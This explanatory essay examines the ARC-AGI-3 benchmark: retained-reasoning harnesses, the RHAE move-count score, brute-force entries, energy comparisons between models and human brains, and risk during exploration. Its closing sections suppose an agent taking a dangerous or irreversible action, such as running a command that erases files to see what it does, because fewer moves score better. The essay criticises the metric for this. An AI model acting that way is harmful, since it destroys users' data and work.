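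GPT-6 Astra made fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. According to ARC Prize, it turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of the game and plan ahead. An agent reaches the maximum RHAE score for a level by making 13% fewer moves than the baseline, so making even fewer earns no extra credit. With retained reasoning, the best models now score so close to 100% that the benchmark can hardly distinguish them, although their scores with the standard harness still differ widely.

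ARC Prize doesn't regard Astra's result as proof of human-level general intelligence. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike many problems outside the benchmark.

### What retained reasoning changed

OpenAI looked into Sol's low score and found that the standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and ideas behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the history grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

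OpenAI then let Sol keep its reasoning and summarised the history when it became too long. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text.

Astra's results show a similar effect. TNW reports that Astra scored 96.7% with retained reasoning even when its reasoning effort was set to "none". ARC Prize compared the 167 combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved under both harnesses. With retained reasoning, Astra used 49% fewer tokens and finished 3.66 times as fast.

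These results are some of the best evidence for Chollet's suggestion that learners that use information well also tend to save energy. An agent that forgets what it has learned has to repeat either its moves or its thinking, so good memory reduces both. The simulated foragers that couldn't remember where food patches were had a related problem.

It is debatable whether agents should get this help in a test of general intelligence. Chollet told The Decoder that he accepts general-purpose settings available to every customer, as long as testers report them and the cost. He was more concerned about software designed specifically for these games. With a harness from researchers at Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a version of one game, compared with 0% without it. On another game, it scored 0% with or without the harness.

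The Foundation's contest does allow entrants to build systems for the benchmark. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. Its agents test ideas about a game's rules in short bursts of moves, then save confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts to files they can consult later. Nobody trained the agents in how to explore. Faisal reports that another team, Tufa Labs, won the contest with 72.56% on the final private games.

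### Does a high score mean good exploration?

RHAE counts the moves an agent makes to learn the rules together with the moves it makes to win. An agent that explores for 2 moves and then takes 18 to reach the goal therefore gets the same score as one that explores for 10 and then takes 10, even though the first may be better at exploring and worse at planning.

An observer could partly separate the two by working out the fewest moves a player who already knew the game would need. *ARC-AGI-3* compares people's best first attempts with an estimate of the shortest possible solution, and attributes the difference to exploring and learning the rules. If a level takes at least 12 moves and an agent completes it in 20, the other 8 went on exploration or mistakes, and a replay might show which.

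Agents could also complete some early games without learning much about them. ARC Prize held a contest in the summer of 2025 with three public and three private preview games, and concluded afterwards that some of them were "too friendly to random search". The winner, StochasticGoose, used a small neural network to predict which moves would change the picture. In one public game it made nearly 350 fruitless clicks before it learned where to click. It completed 18 levels in 255,964 moves and scored 12.58%. Fluxonian, an entry based on a language model, completed only 5 levels but scored 8.04%, in 11,890 moves. Counting moves therefore reduced the reward for brute force but did not remove it.

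The Foundation tested the full benchmark with programs that pressed keys at random for up to a million steps, and required that these programs complete no level after the first. A random player has a 1 in 355 chance of winning the first level of one public game, but first levels count least toward the score. The squared ratio and the limit on moves further reduce the score from brute force.

A more lasting objection is that RHAE rewards thinking over trying. The human testers received $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they solved. They could earn more by solving games quickly, but not by making fewer moves. So when they could either think for a minute or press a key to see what happened, it made sense to press the key, though some testers did replay levels to improve their efficiency. A model could think for as long as its settings allowed without lowering its score.

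Part of Astra's advantage over people may therefore come from this difference in incentives. But the models didn't know that the number of moves affected their score either, since OpenAI says they aren't told how they will be scored.

Whether an agent should think or try something depends on the resources a trial uses and how easily it can be undone. An hour of calculation that avoids one experiment is worthwhile in an automated laboratory where each experiment takes a day and a rare chemical, but it would be wasted in a game with an undo key. Because RHAE counts actions, it scores every game as if it were more like the laboratory.

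### Energy

Over the median successful attempt, a human brain running on 20 watts uses

20 W × 8.1/60 h = 2.7 watt-hours.

Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. That price also has to cover chips, buildings, staff, research and any profit, and a company can set it above or below its costs, so it isn't a measure of energy. For example, the human testers' fees came to about $13 to $16 per game attempted, but ARC Prize calculates that the energy their brains used was worth about $0.0007 per game, at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour.

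The price can still be used to estimate Astra's energy use roughly, by assuming what share of it went to electricity. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, $342 would buy 1,710 kilowatt-hours. If electricity made up only 1% of the price, Astra used about 17 kilowatt-hours per game, more than 6,000 times as much as the brain. For Astra to have used as little energy as the brain, electricity would have to make up less than one part in 600,000 of the price. Astra therefore very likely used far more energy than a person while making fewer moves, although the price isn't enough to work out how much more.

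Frieder's system allows a more direct estimate, because it ran for nine hours on a single graphics card, an RTX PRO 6000. Cards of this type can draw up to 600 watts, so at full power the run would use 5.4 kilowatt-hours, or about a dollar of electricity. If the run covered 55 games, that is 98 watt-hours per game, 36 times what a person's brain uses. The rest of the computer would use additional energy.

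The comparison also depends on what counts as the person's energy. The whole body uses about 100 watts at rest, or 13.5 watt-hours in 8.1 minutes, and the system uses only about seven times as much. Neither figure includes the energy used to train the model or raise the person.

Frieder's system and Astra played different games, so their scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, one scored about three-quarters as much as the other using roughly a dollar's worth of electricity, while the other had a bill of almost $19,000. RHAE doesn't measure such differences, so ARC Prize shows cost next to score. Its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes the relationship between them as "a key measure of efficiency".

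Counting actions works much better as a proxy when comparing runs of the same model. ARC Prize ran Astra at several levels of reasoning effort, which control how much it thinks.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | With retained reasoning | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
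| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With the standard harness, the setting with the most thinking scored highest and cost the least. ARC Prize explains that Astra needed fewer moves at that setting, and so fewer calls to the model. Since all these runs used the same model, their cost is a reasonable guide to how much computing, and therefore energy, each one used. With retained reasoning, costs again fell as effort rose, but the scores were too close to the maximum to show a clear pattern.

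Fewer moves save energy only if the energy per move doesn't rise too much. An agent's total is

energy = n × (m + t),

where n is the number of moves, m is the energy needed to make a move and t is the energy used to think about it. Suppose a quick agent makes 20 moves and uses 50 joules to think about each, while a careful agent makes 10 moves and uses 400 joules. If they are robots that need 500 joules to make a move, the quick one uses 11,000 joules in total and the careful one 9,000. In a computer game, where making a move uses almost nothing, the quick one uses 1,000 joules and the careful one 4,000.

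The number of actions therefore reflects energy use better for robots and animals, which often use a lot of energy to move, than for the programs that ARC-AGI-3 tests.

### Danger

Suppose a machine follows one of eight equally likely rules. An agent can identify the rule with one test that gives 3 bits of information but has a 10% chance of destroying the agent, or with three safe tests that give 1 bit each.

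| | One dangerous test | Three safe tests |
|---|---|---|
| Moves | 1 | 3 |
| Information gained if the agent survives | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Chance of death | 10% | 0% |
| Risk per bit | 3.3% | 0% |

The dangerous test scores higher on action efficiency. Chollet's formula doesn't score the safe tests higher either, because both methods provide the same amount of relevant information. His suggestion that information efficiency can stand in for risk efficiency fails here, as it did for the animal looking for an empty burrow.

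In a game, the dangerous test may really be better. If an agent that dies can start again immediately, it will need 1/0.9, or about 1.1, attempts on average before it survives the test. That is still far fewer than three moves. If death also sets the agent back by k moves, the expected number is

(1 + 0.1k)/0.9.

This equals 3 when k is 17. To minimize its moves, an agent should therefore choose the dangerous test unless dying would set it back by more than 17 moves.

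RHAE accounts for danger only through the extra moves needed to recover from a loss. At least one ARC-AGI-3 level gives the player three lives, and a player that loses one and has to repeat part of the level makes more moves. But the score can't represent a loss that no number of moves would repair, such as a destroyed robot or a deleted database with no backup.

If death is final, the dangerous test saves two moves but carries a 10% chance that the agent loses everything it could do afterwards. The test is worthwhile only if the agent's whole future is worth less than 20 moves.

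A high score on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore weak evidence that an agent will explore safely elsewhere. It shows that the agent can learn from few trials, which will help it avoid danger if it also recognises which trials are dangerous. But an agent could get the same score by always choosing the most informative move, however dangerous that move would be outside a game.

### When fewer moves do mean less energy and danger

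If every move has the same small chance p of causing serious harm, independently of the others, the chance of harm over n moves is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each move carries a 1% chance of harm, the total chance is 9.6% over 10 moves and 18.2% over 20, so an agent that makes half as many moves nearly halves its danger. It also uses exactly half the energy if each move, including the thinking behind it, uses the same amount.

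Foraging honeybees come fairly close to this case if we count time outside the hive instead of moves. Prado and colleagues found that a bee's risk of death per hour of foraging was roughly constant, so a bee that learned a route in half the flying time would face about half the danger while learning it.

An agent that makes half as many moves as another is safer as long as its average danger per move is less than about twice the other's, so the moves don't all have to be identical. A robot that maps a building by driving slowly along its corridors might meet that condition, because one stretch of corridor is much like another. It might not if it could shorten the trip by driving down a staircase.

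The condition is hard to meet for an agent that works on a computer. Reading a hundred files may be harmless, while a single command can erase all of them. Counting actions would favour an agent that ran the command to see what it did over one that first read the manual page by page.
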